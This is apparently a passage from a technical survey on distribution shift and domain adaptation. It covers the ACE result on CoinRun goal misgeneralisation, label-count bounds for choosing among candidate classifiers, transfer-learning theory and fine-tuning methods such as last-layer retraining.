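The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards. ACE used the images from these levels to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person compared an example image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen reward function. A "prudent" version used the average of the two rewards instead of asking a person to choose.

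| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.4% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beat random moves by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the standard agent. In absolute terms, the standard agent missed the coin in 41% of levels and ACE missed it in 28%. They present the CoinRun problem as solved in their title and abstract, and suggest that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation. In Fortune (2023), Rebecca Gorman, a co-author and the company's chief executive, described the algorithm as much better at avoiding false connections.

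The experiment shows the agent turning back for coins that the standard agent ignored, but it covers one game and includes no comparison with DivDis or D-BAT. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot reproduce the result from the paper. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* confirmed the original failure but did not test ACE. The claim that ACE needs no new reward information holds only for the prudent version, because the best result relies on a human choice that serves as a target label.

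### How many labels settle the choice

When only the shape and colour rules are possible, half the target inputs can decide between them, so k random labels include at least one deciding input with probability

1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If the rules disagree on half of the target inputs, three random labels have an 87.5% chance of including a disagreement, and seven have a 99.2% chance. If the rules disagree on only 1% of the target, it takes 299 random labels to reach a 95% chance. A learner that searches the unlabelled inputs first can pick out a red square, where the rules disagree, and needs only that one label, however rare red squares are.

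One label isn't enough to choose among all four rules. If a red square has label 0, both the shape rule and the rule that requires a red circle still fit. A blue circle then separates them, because the shape rule labels it 1 and the other rule labels it 0. Two labels therefore identify one rule among four. If each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, N rules require about log₂ N labels, or 10 for a thousand rules and 20 for a million.

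A label can't always split the rules evenly. With 1,000 equally common inputs and 1,000 rules, each of which predicts 1 for a different input and 0 for all the others, a label of 0 eliminates just one rule, so the learner may need 999 labels. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes how the disagreement coefficient captures this difference for learners that query only where the surviving rules disagree. For each share r, the calculation takes all rules that differ from the true one on at most that share of inputs, and finds the share of inputs on which any of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this second share to r. It is 1 for the shape and colour rules alone and 500 for the thousand rules. Choosing the wrong one of the thousand does little harm, though, because any two of them differ on only 0.2% of inputs.

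Random labels also need only increase with the logarithm of N. A rule with a target error of at least ε matches k random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. To eliminate all such rules with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

k ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, this gives 58 labels for 16 rules, 100 for a thousand and 169 for a million. The calculation assumes that the labels are correct and one of the rules is perfect.

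Neither assumption is realistic for trained heads, so the learner has to compare error rates instead of eliminating a head after one mistake. Lee and colleagues proved that

m = 2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in target error between the best head and the next best. For two heads and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 36 labels if Δ is one half and 877 if Δ is 10 percentage points. With 16 heads, the figures rise only to 52 and 1,293, so a small gap between heads is much more costly than a large number of them.

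Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random and the learner requests labels only for red squares and blue circles. Each label then agrees with the shape rule with probability 90%. A majority of three labels picks the right rule 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five 99.1% of the time. If the rules disagree on 1% of the target, finding five disagreements takes about 500 random labels. Lee and colleagues' formula would give about 137,000, because it treats each head's error separately and ignores that both heads make the same mistakes wherever they agree.

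More labels don't help if the labelling errors are systematic. For example, if the people who label the birds judge them by the background, extra labels will only make the learner more confident in the head that wrongly relies on the background.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles, labelling one well-chosen example was enough to find the better of two heads, while choosing examples at random worked with 32 labels.

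### When none of the candidates is right

These label counts are useful only if a good rule is among the candidates. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the source label perfectly, and checked whether any of the four heads had learned to use each picture. The best head for the digits reached 99.4% accuracy. The best head for the most difficult pictures, which showed everyday objects and animals, reached only 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%, so having more labels would not have made it possible to choose a good head for them. A model trained directly on those pictures reached 68.7%.

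The network's features may also omit the necessary information. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their further investigation suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, adding a new head to the finished network would not produce an agent that fetches coins. DivDis trains the features and the heads together, but it still depends on training to find the right features.

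Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, explain why varied predictions are not enough. Take four target inputs and these eight ways to label them:

1111, 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110.

Any two of the eight rules agree on at most half the inputs. If one is correct, a learner could have the other seven and none would be right on more than half the inputs. Benoit and colleagues proved that such sets exist more generally, with nearly twice as many rules as target inputs. A flexible network can represent all of these labellings, so the method also needs biases that favour plausible rules.

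Their experiments support this. They always used the best available head, as if the learner had chosen perfectly, so any failure came from the candidates. Switching from the best to the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and adding heads did not make up for the loss. On the bird task, D-BAT with the second-best network scored 57.1% with either two or five models.

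*REALITrees* (2026) lists every small decision tree that fits the labelled data nearly as well as the best one, rather than relying on chance to produce varied candidates. It then requests labels where those trees disagree. The list covers the whole chosen class of trees, but the true rule may lie outside that class.

The unlabelled data must also include inputs where the misleading correlation fails. If the target contains only red circles and blue squares, the two rules give the same label to every input, and no method based on disagreement can tell them apart. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis works best when the misleading rule is right on half the unlabelled inputs, and D-BAT when it is wrong on all of them. With other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points.

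With the coloured shapes, for example, if the unlabelled inputs are all red squares and blue circles, the shape and colour rules always give opposite predictions, which D-BAT rewards and DivDis penalises. If all four combinations are equally common, the two rules are independent, which suits DivDis. D-BAT then also rewards the second model for contradicting the colour rule on red circles, where that rule matches the source labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two objectives according to an estimate of how often the misleading rule is right, but this is difficult to estimate without already knowing the true rule.

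Which network performs best can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and built two unlabelled sets for D-BAT. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet, a common type of image network, reached 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet reached 77.0%. Benoit and colleagues designed the datasets to produce this reversal, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

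Training cannot directly maximise the number of disagreements between two models, so it minimises a smooth substitute loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that minimising either of two published substitutes does not necessarily maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data, and proposes a replacement that could also serve methods such as D-BAT. A better loss would help a learner find the rule that disagrees most with its first model, but that rule may still be wrong.

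## How much a labelled target example is worth

If none of the candidate rules is good enough, the learner has to use the labelled target examples to help train a better one. It then has a large source sample that may be misleading and a target sample so small that chance variation makes it unreliable.

### Mixing source and target error

The work in which Ben-David and colleagues proved their three-term bound also contains a theorem about training on both samples at once. With nₛ labelled source examples and nₜ labelled target examples, the learner minimises

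a × (average loss on the target sample) + (1 − a) × (average loss on the source sample),

where a is between 0 and 1. Setting a to 1 uses only the target sample, and setting it to 0 uses only the source. Setting it to nₜ/(nₛ + nₜ) counts every example equally.

For any classifier in the class, the bias from the source, meaning the gap between this mixed error and the target error, is at most (1 − a)A, where A is half the divergence between the domains plus the joint error λ. Chance variation depends on the effective sample size, as defined for reweighting. Since each target example has a weight of a/nₜ and each source example a weight of (1 − a)/nₛ, it is

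n_eff = 1 / (a²/nₜ + (1 − a)²/nₛ).

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem states that the trained classifier's target error exceeds the lowest in the class by at most

√(d/n_eff) + (1 − a)A,

where d is the VC dimension. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, for instance, using only the target sample gives an effective sample size of 1,000 and no bias. Counting every example equally raises the effective sample size to 11,000 but lets in 91% of the bias.

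### When to ignore the source

Suppose a learner starts with the target sample alone and moves a small share s of the weight to the source. The first term of the bound falls by about s√(d/nₜ), and the second rises by sA. The move lowers the bound only if √(d/nₜ) is greater than A, which means

nₜ < d/A².

The bound is a convex function of a, so if moving a small share doesn't lower it, moving a larger one doesn't either. Once there are d/A² target labels, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source, however many source examples are available.

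Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with a VC dimension of 1,601 and an A of 0.715, chosen to resemble their product-review data. The threshold is then about 3,130 target labels, and halving A would quadruple it. The table shows the weights that minimise the bound for a learner with 1,000 target labels, which is below the threshold.

| Source examples | Best weight on the target sample (a) | Weight of one target example, relative to one source example |
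|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 8.4 |

As the source sample grows, the best total weight on the target sample approaches zero, but the weight of each target example relative to a source example keeps growing. Ben-David and colleagues write that a very small source sample should be ignored even when target labels are scarce. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because it always gives the source some weight when the number of target labels is below the threshold.

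They tested the theory on their Amazon reviews, again with clothing as the target. They varied the weight a, the source product type and the size of each sample. The target error, plotted against a, had roughly the same shape as the bound, and the value of a that minimised the bound also gave a low error. More target labels lowered the error and raised the best value of a. With enough target labels, training on the target alone worked best.

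They caution that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. The same caution applies to the threshold of 3,130, which leaves out the theorem's constants and logarithmic factor and would be more than 300,000 with them included. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on error, so source data may still be useful above the threshold.

*Help Me Help You* (2024) proves a true limit of this kind for linear regression with d inputs. Suppose the label noise has variance σ², and the best predictor for the source has an excess target error of at most ε₀, meaning that its expected squared error on the target is at most ε₀ above the lowest possible. Then no learner can guarantee an excess target error below the order of

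min(dσ²/nₜ, ε₀),

however much source data it has. If d is 100, σ² is 1 and ε₀ is 0.1, the two terms are equal at 1,000 target labels. With fewer labels, the learner cannot be sure of doing much better than the source's best predictor. With more, it cannot be sure of doing much better than training on the target alone.

In the hard cases used in this proof, all d coefficients differ slightly between the domains. The source data contain no information about whether each one has gone up or down, so each has to be estimated separately from target labels.

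### Shifts that touch only a few dimensions

Ha and Chen show that far fewer target labels are enough if the shift affects only a few dimensions. They study linear models in which the label causes the d inputs, and measure the excess target error in the same way. They prove that without source data, no learner can guarantee an excess error below the order of d/nₜ, even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs.

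One of their examples has three inputs, whose averages differ between the source and the target. The starting model uses no target labels. It fits the source labels as well as possible while keeping its average prediction the same in both domains. Its coefficients and those of the best target model are

- starting model: (47, 59, 71) / 272;
- best target model: (68, 68, 68) / 272.

The difference is (21, 9, −3) / 272, a multiple of (7, 3, −1). The learner can calculate this direction without any target labels, because it depends only on the averages and covariances of the inputs. The learner then needs target labels only to determine how far to move the coefficients in that direction, which is a single number. A model with 100 inputs would also have one unknown number left under the same kind of shift.

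Ha and Chen apply this idea to three kinds of shift, in each of which r is the number of dimensions that change.

**Hidden factors.** In the target, r hidden factors affect both the inputs and the label. Differences in lighting or imaging equipment might have this structure. The factors make the inputs vary more in r directions, which the learner finds by comparing the covariances of unlabelled source and target inputs. The starting model fits the source labels without using those directions, and the target labels correct it along r directions. If the hidden factors affect only the inputs, the learner needs no target labels, because the covariance between inputs and labels is the same in both domains. The learner can take that covariance from the source and combine it with the covariance of the target inputs.

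When r of the d inputs influence other inputs differently in the target than in the source, the best coefficients for the remaining d − r inputs stay the same. The learner therefore starts with ordinary least squares on the source. It then fits the target labels under a limit on the total absolute change in the coefficients, which tends to leave most of them nearly unchanged. This method doesn't need unlabelled target inputs.

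**Effects of the label.** The label may also affect the inputs differently in the target, as when a disease produces different symptoms in another population. The learner needs at least r + 1 sources in which these effects differ, and the target's change must be a combination of the changes among those sources. The starting model uses only combinations of inputs that depend on the label in the same way in every source. Methods that align the overall distribution of inputs can fail badly under this kind of shift.

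If the other samples are large enough, each method has an excess target error of the order of r/nₜ, up to logarithmic factors. Ha and Chen prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, although their proof for changes in the label's effects covers only learners without unlabelled target inputs. If 5 out of 100 dimensions change, 100 target labels should therefore be worth roughly as much as 2,000 would be without source data.

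### Fine-tuning from several starting points

A learner often doesn't know which kind of shift it faces. Ha and Chen therefore propose multi-adaptive-start fine-tuning (MASFT):

1. Train several starting models without target labels, each suited to a different kind of shift.
2. Fine-tune each one on the labelled target examples, changing only what its kind of shift allows.
3. Keep the model with the lowest error on a separate set of labelled target examples.

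With M sources, this produces 2M + 1 candidates. The number of validation labels needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as with any choice among finitely many rules. But with n_val validation labels, the guarantee includes an added error of order √(log M / n_val), and this error falls much more slowly with more labels than r/nₜ does. With four sources, 100 fine-tuning labels and r = 5, it takes about 550 validation labels to bring the added error down to r/nₜ, ignoring constants.

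In simulations, MASFT did better than this suggests. Ha and Chen generated data with 100 inputs and gave the learner 100 target labels for fine-tuning and 100 for validation. The table shows average excess target error.

| Method | Hidden factors (r = 5) | Links between inputs (r = 5) | Effects of the label (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on one source | 53.6 | 1.82 | 17.3 |
| Matching starting model, no target labels | 24.9 | 1.82 | 0.84 |
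| Matching model after fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| MASFT | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Target only, 100 labels | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 10,000 |
| Target only, 2,000 to 2,500 labels | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.09 |

The last row uses the number of labels that, according to the theory, is equivalent to fine-tuning with 100 labels. The results are fairly close for hidden factors and for effects of the label. For links between inputs, the fine-tuned model's error is nearly six times as high, although Ha and Chen describe it as slightly worse.

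The target-only results with 100 labels exaggerate the benefit of source data, because least squares is extremely unstable when there are as many coefficients as examples. A penalty on large coefficients would have helped. But the choice of method clearly mattered. When there were hidden factors, the fine-tuning method designed for changes in the label's effects had an error of 54.6, no better than least squares trained on one source.

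The gains on real data were smaller. One experiment used a laboratory device that shines coloured light through polarisers onto sensors. The task was to predict the red light's setting from ten other variables, and the researchers intervened on the device to approximate the three shifts. With 40 labels for fine-tuning and 40 for validation, MASFT had mean squared errors of 0.046, 0.050 and 0.057, compared with 0.054, 0.054 and 0.066 for training on 40 target labels alone. With only ten inputs, a learner can do fairly well without source data.

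Ha and Chen also predicted the moisture content of corn from near-infrared measurements, adapting a model from one instrument to another. MASFT used 24 labels for fine-tuning and 12 for validation, and its errors on two target instruments were 0.020 and 0.022. Training on 24 target labels alone gave errors of 0.036 and 0.032, and training on 56 gave 0.020 and 0.018. In four tests on mangoes, MASFT's error was 2% to 27% lower than the error from training on 60 target labels. But MASFT also used 120 validation labels in those tests, and in a fairer comparison the target-only model might have been trained on most of the 180 labels.

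The theory covers only linear models and squared error. Ha and Chen leave open how to apply it to images and other data in which the inputs depend on hidden causes in nonlinear ways.

### No assumptions about how the domains differ

In their work on rural clinics, Dwork and colleagues assume nothing about how the target relates to the sources. As described earlier, the learner has to come within ε of the worst model that survives all k sources. Without target data, this takes of the order of

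β/(β − α)² × k × d

labelled source examples in the worst case, where survivors may have an error of up to β on each source and at least one model has an error of at most α on all of them.

They then give the learner some labelled target examples as well. The source requirement stays the same, up to constant factors, until the number of target labels reaches the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. That is also roughly the number with which ordinary training on the target alone meets the goal, without any source data.

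Suppose there are 50 hospitals, α is 5%, β is 10%, ε is 10% and d is 100. Leaving out constants and the terms for δ, the learner needs about 200,000 source labels or about 10,000 target labels. Having 1,000 target labels doesn't substantially reduce the number of source labels needed. If the benchmark makes no errors on the target, as in some cases, then on the order of d/ε target labels, or about 1,000 here, can replace the source labels, but with fewer than that the learner still needs the source labels.

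The expression d/ε² has the same form as Ben-David and colleagues' threshold of d/A². Training on the target alone takes roughly d/ε² labels to reduce the excess error to ε, and roughly d/A² to reduce it to A.

This worst-case result relies on hard cases in which a small target sample cannot identify the good model among many alternatives. In easier cases, a few labels may be enough. For example, the shape and colour rules disagree on half the target inputs, so labels for a handful of randomly chosen inputs will almost certainly show which rule is right. The theorem shows that, without further assumptions, no learner is guaranteed to succeed with so few labels.

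Ha and Chen's result is compatible with it because they make such assumptions. They restrict the shift to r dimensions and specify what kind of change it is, so the source and unlabelled data rule out most possible target models before the learner sees any target labels. In the example with three inputs, the learner then has only one number to estimate from target labels, whereas it would have to estimate all three coefficients if they could take any values.

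Ha and Chen study how many target labels a learner needs when source data are plentiful, whereas Dwork and colleagues study how many source labels it needs when target labels are few. Even in Ha and Chen's theory, a few target labels do not make up for a small source sample. Under hidden factors, for example, their bound includes a term of order d/nₛ, which target labels do not reduce.

### When both domains have the same best classifier

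Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, make an assumption that falls between these two. The classifier that is best on the source must also be best on the target, but the domains may otherwise differ in any way. A classifier's excess error in a domain is its error minus the lowest error in the class. The transfer exponent ρ measures how well a low excess error on the source carries over to the target. It is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies

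(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error)

for every classifier in the class.

Suppose the classifiers are cut-offs on a line and the labels contain no noise. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 is then wrong on 5% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. The target error is at most twice the source error, so ρ is 1 and C is 2. Two source examples are worth about one target example, because a source input is half as likely as a target input to fall near the true cut-off.

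Now suppose the inputs run from −1 to 1 with a true cut-off of 0. Target inputs are spread evenly, but source inputs become rarer towards 0, with density |x|. A cut-off of 0.1 misclassifies 0.5% of the source and 5% of the target, while one of 0.01 misclassifies 0.005% of the source and 0.5% of the target. Reducing the target error by a factor of 10 therefore means reducing the source error by a factor of 100, so ρ is 2.

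Swapping the two domains makes the source more informative than the target, with a ρ of one half. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. It can also happen when source labels are cleaner, as when laboratory data is used to train a model for noisy outdoor conditions. Symmetric measures, such as the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, cannot show that transfer is easier in one direction than the other.

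Without label noise, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the lowest excess target error that a learner can guarantee is

min((d/nₛ)^(1/ρ), d/nₜ).

For cut-offs, d is 1, which gives these approximate exchange rates:

| ρ | Target labels that 10,000 source labels are worth |
|---|---|
| ½ | 100 million |
| 1 | 10,000, divided by C |
| 2 | 100 |

Label noise slows learning from both samples. In the noisiest case that the theory covers, the two terms become (d/nₛ)^(1/(2ρ)) and √(d/nₜ).

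These rates show how much the divergence can understate the value of source data. In the example with ρ at 1, cut-offs of 0 and 1 disagree on the whole target but only half the source, so A is one half. Under the simplified threshold of d/A², the learner would ignore the source once it had four target labels, even though a million source labels would be worth about half a million target labels.

The formula takes the smaller of two terms, so the learner could use only the more informative sample and lose at most a constant factor. But ρ is unknown, so the learner doesn't know which sample that is. Training one classifier on each sample and comparing them on held-out target labels can add an error of the order of 1/√nₜ. With 100 target labels that is about 10%, which could hide the advantage of a source classifier that is wrong only 1% of the time. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead keep every classifier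 whose source error is close to the lowest, then pick the one with the lowest error on the target sample. This achieves the best possible rate without knowledge of ρ.

The choice becomes harder if the learner must also decide how complex a model to use. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) shows that source data can still help a great deal, but that in some situations no procedure can match a learner that knows the relevant facts about the distributions, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

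The role of target labels also depends heavily on the assumption that the source and target share a best classifier. *Adaptive transfer learning* (2021) points out that in settings like this one, source data alone are eventually enough, and target labels only speed up learning. That paper allows more flexible relations between the domains, but learning is then slower. Hanneke and Kpotufe can also drop the assumption, but their guarantee for learning from the source must then include the excess target error of the source's best classifier, which more source data cannot remove.

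If the two domains share a best classifier, unlabelled inputs can help a learner decide which labels to buy. When two source labels are worth one target label, for example, source labels are the better purchase if each costs less than half as much as a target label. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner can use unlabelled inputs to make these decisions nearly optimally without estimating how far apart the domains are, although they describe their procedures as theoretical. Unlabelled inputs cannot show whether the domains share a best classifier, so a learner that buys only source labels cannot discover that they don't.

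## Adapting pretrained models with unlabelled data and a few examples

The learners in the previous section use only their source and target samples. Developers now pretrain most neural networks on a large, general collection of images or text, so labelled data are needed only to adapt a model that already computes useful features.

### What the pretraining data contained

Pretraining makes it hard to tell domain adaptation from OOD generalisation. Suppose a developer takes a network pretrained on web images, trains it on labelled photographs and uses it on sketches. If the web images included unlabelled sketches, the network has already learned from target inputs, as in unsupervised domain adaptation. If those sketches had captions naming the objects, the network has had something close to target labels. If there were no sketches, this is OOD generalisation. The developer does the same work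 in all three cases and may not know which one applies, because few people outside the organisation that built the network know exactly what it was trained on.

Including target inputs in the pretraining data does not determine which rule is right. In the coloured-shapes example, a network pretrained on unlabelled images of all four combinations could learn one feature for shape and another for colour. The source labels would still fit both rules, but the learner would only have to weight the two features, which takes far fewer labels than learning to recognise shapes from scratch.

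### Continued pretraining on target text

A developer with plenty of unlabelled target text can continue pretraining on it. A language model learns to predict words from their context, so the text supplies its own answers. Training minimises

−Σ log p(word | context), summed over the words to be predicted.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested further pretraining on unlabelled text, using eight classification tasks from four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews. A second phase of pretraining on text from the domain improved performance, whether labelled examples were plentiful or scarce. Pretraining on the task's own unlabelled text improved it further. When no large collection from the domain was available, adding similar passages to the task's text was a good alternative, and simple selection methods could find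 them.

A model can learn how a domain uses language by predicting words in unlabelled text from that domain. For example, "positive" is good news in a restaurant review but often bad news in a biopsy report, and the model can learn the difference from the surrounding words. It still needs labels to learn which reports a hospital wants to flag.

Continued pretraining can also make a model forget. The loss covers only the new text, so an update that improves predictions on it can damage abilities that those predictions don't require. Average scores may hide this damage, as they did when Lin and colleagues tracked Llama-3.2-3B on individual problems during majority-vote training. Developers therefore have to test an adapted model on its old tasks as well as its new one, and check individual tasks as well as the average.

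### Contrastive pretraining without alignment

Contrastive pretraining learns from unlabelled images. It makes two random alterations of each image, such as different crops or colours, and trains the network to give them similar features while giving different images dissimilar ones. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrained networks this way on source and target images together, then trained them on source labels.

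They compared the results with DANN, the self-training method SENTRY and ordinary training on the source. The table gives target accuracy. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the target contains different varieties of the source classes, such as polar bears instead of black bears. The results in the last column also used unlabelled images from other related domains, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

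| Dataset | Best rival | Contrastive pretraining | With extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (average of 12 pairs) | 45.8% (DANN) | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Living-17 | 75.5% (SENTRY) | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Entity-30 | 58.9% (SENTRY) | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% (ordinary training) | 75.4% | Not tested |

An earlier adaptation method, Dirt-T, had already reached 75.3% on the last dataset, so contrastive pretraining matched the best methods more often than it beat them. Part of DANN's score on DomainNet also came from using the same image alterations, and DANN reached only 38.4% without them.

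Contrastive pretraining did this without aligning the domains. On DomainNet, a classifier given the features of same-class images from two domains misidentified the domain only 7.5% of the time. By the proxy distance formula, this error rate gives a divergence of about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 2. DANN's features made the domains harder to distinguish, with an error of 13.6%, but they were also far from aligned.

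Shen and colleagues explain the result with four images: a sketch and a photograph of a clock, and a sketch and a photograph of a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. After heavy alteration, images can look alike, and pretraining draws together the features of images that often do. Suppose the strength of this connection is

- 10 between altered versions of the same image;
- 6 between images of the same class from different domains;
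- 5 between images of different classes from the same domain;
- 3 between images that differ in both.

If the network has room for three features, Shen and colleagues show that it learns the three strongest patterns in these connections. The strongest has the same value for every image and is therefore useless. The other candidates are:

| Image | Class | Domain | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
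| Butterfly sketch | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Clock photograph | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Butterfly photograph | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The strength of a pattern is the sum of any one image's connections to images with the same value, minus the sum of its connections to images with the opposite value. The class pattern scores 10 + 6 − 5 − 3 = 8, the domain pattern 10 + 5 − 6 − 3 = 6 and the mixed pattern 10 + 3 − 6 − 5 = 2. The network therefore learns the class and domain patterns and drops the mixed one. A classifier trained on the sketches must rely on the class feature, because the domain feature is the same for both sketches, so it labels both photographs correctly. The domain feature still separates sketches from photographs perfectly, but the classifier does not use it.

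The class and mixed patterns are identical on the sketches and opposite on the photographs, so the source labels could not have determined which to keep. The choice depends on the unlabelled images, and it can be wrong. If the last three strengths were 3, 6 and 5, the class pattern would score 2 and the mixed pattern 6. The network would drop the class pattern, and the classifier would get both photographs wrong.

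The method therefore depends on the assumption that altering an image is less likely to change both its class and its domain than to change just one of them. Shen and colleagues tested this on DomainNet by training classifiers to distinguish altered images. The classifiers were wrong 32.9% of the time when only the class differed, 27.4% when only the domain differed and 25.1% when both did. This order matches the theory, though the last two figures are close. Checking the assumption on a new target requires class labels for its images.

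Other experiments support the explanation. Images that are hard for a domain classifier to assign to one domain connect the domains. When Shen and colleagues left these images out of pretraining, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than when they left out the same number at random. A formula based on the measured connections also explained 78% of the variation in accuracy across the 12 DomainNet pairs, although its two adjustable parameters were fitted to only those 12 pairs.

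### Retraining only the last layer

A pretrained network may have learned the right features and still give them the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained them on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on the usual images and on images of the same kinds of birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group.

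| Training images with a matching background | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it relied heavily on backgrounds. Yet it recognised birds almost as well as the first network when the backgrounds were removed.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features φ(x) fixed and retrains only the final layer, which computes the score v·φ(x). In the coloured-shapes example, let the shape feature be 1 for circles and −1 for squares, and the colour feature 1 for red and −1 for blue. A network that relies on colour might compute

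score = 0.1 × shape + 1 × colour,

and predict label 1 when the score is positive. A red square scores 0.9 and gets the wrong label. Retraining the two weights on labelled red squares and blue circles makes the shape weight larger than the colour weight, and the network then labels all four combinations correctly.

Few labels are enough because only the last layer is retrained. The ResNet-50 in the bird experiment has about 25 million parameters, but with two classes its last layer needs only 2,048 weights and an offset. However, the labelled examples must include cases where the misleading correlation fails. If every circle were red and every square blue, the examples could not determine how much weight to give colour and how much to give shape. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining on held-out examples worked much better than reusing examples from the original training set.

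They report that the method matches or beats more elaborate ones on standard tests of misleading features. But it can't supply a feature the network never learned. In one experiment, a network without pretraining had to distinguish cars from trucks in images that also contained a handwritten 0 or 1. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network still did not distinguish the vehicles well after its last layer was retrained. Retraining worked when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, and also when the vehicles were replaced by other digits or items of clothing.

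### How full fine-tuning distorts features

The usual alternative is full fine-tuning, which updates every layer. This gives it more freedom to fit the task, but Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can do worse on a new domain. They trained pretrained networks on labelled source data in three ways and tested them on ten shifted datasets, using no target data for training or for choosing settings.

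| Layers trained | Average accuracy on the source | Average accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how full fine-tuning can go wrong. Let each input have two measurements, and let the true value to predict be

y = 2x₁ + 2x₂.

The pretrained network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ are both 1. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 0. The source contains only the input (1, 0), with the value 2.

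Training only the last layer gives v = 2, and the predictions are right for every input. Full fine-tuning changes both v and b₁, and with very small steps it ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The prediction for the source input is still correct, at 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was 0 throughout training, so the network predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for the target input (0, 1).

The pretrained features were perfect, and fine-tuning distorted them by changing one part and not the other. Training the last layer first avoids this. Once v is 2, the source error is 0, so training the whole network changes nothing. If the features are imperfect, training the whole network can still improve the fit, and the features have to change less because the last layer starts from a good value.

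Kumar and colleagues proved that stopping early does not fix the distortion in two-layer linear networks. Even with perfect pretrained features, full fine-tuning from a random last layer has some error on the new domain at every step. They checked this in real networks, using target labels to pick the best stopping point and learning rate for each method. Accuracy with full fine-tuning rose to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% from training only the last layer.

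Their measurements of the features gave the theory more mixed support. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images only 13% farther than those of target images, a small difference given how much the theory depends on it. Training in two stages moved both sets of features nearly 20 times less than full fine-tuning did.

The averages also depend a good deal on DomainNet, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only the last layer scored 79.7%. Without DomainNet, the average gap shrinks from about seven points to five. Full fine-tuning did better on two datasets built to resemble the source closely, by nearly ten points on one of them. It can also do better if the pretrained features are poor, since there is less to preserve.

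Teterwak and colleagues' later results with CLIP fit this account. The model did worse on new domains after ordinary training on the source data, but improved when training kept it close to its pretrained state.

### Choosing which layers to tune

With labelled target examples, the problem is no longer just how to avoid damage, because the learner can see what needs to change. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on a source and then tuned one part at a time on a small labelled target sample. Which part worked best depended on the shift:

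- For blurred or noisy images, it was the first block of layers, which responds to fine visual detail.
- For new varieties of the same classes, it was a middle block.
- For changes in how features relate to labels, it was the last layer.

In an artificial example of the last case, the researchers numbered ten classes from 0 to 9 and replaced every target label y with 9 − y. The images stayed the same, so the network's features were still good and only the final step from features to labels had to change. This is concept shift, so unlabelled images could not have revealed it.

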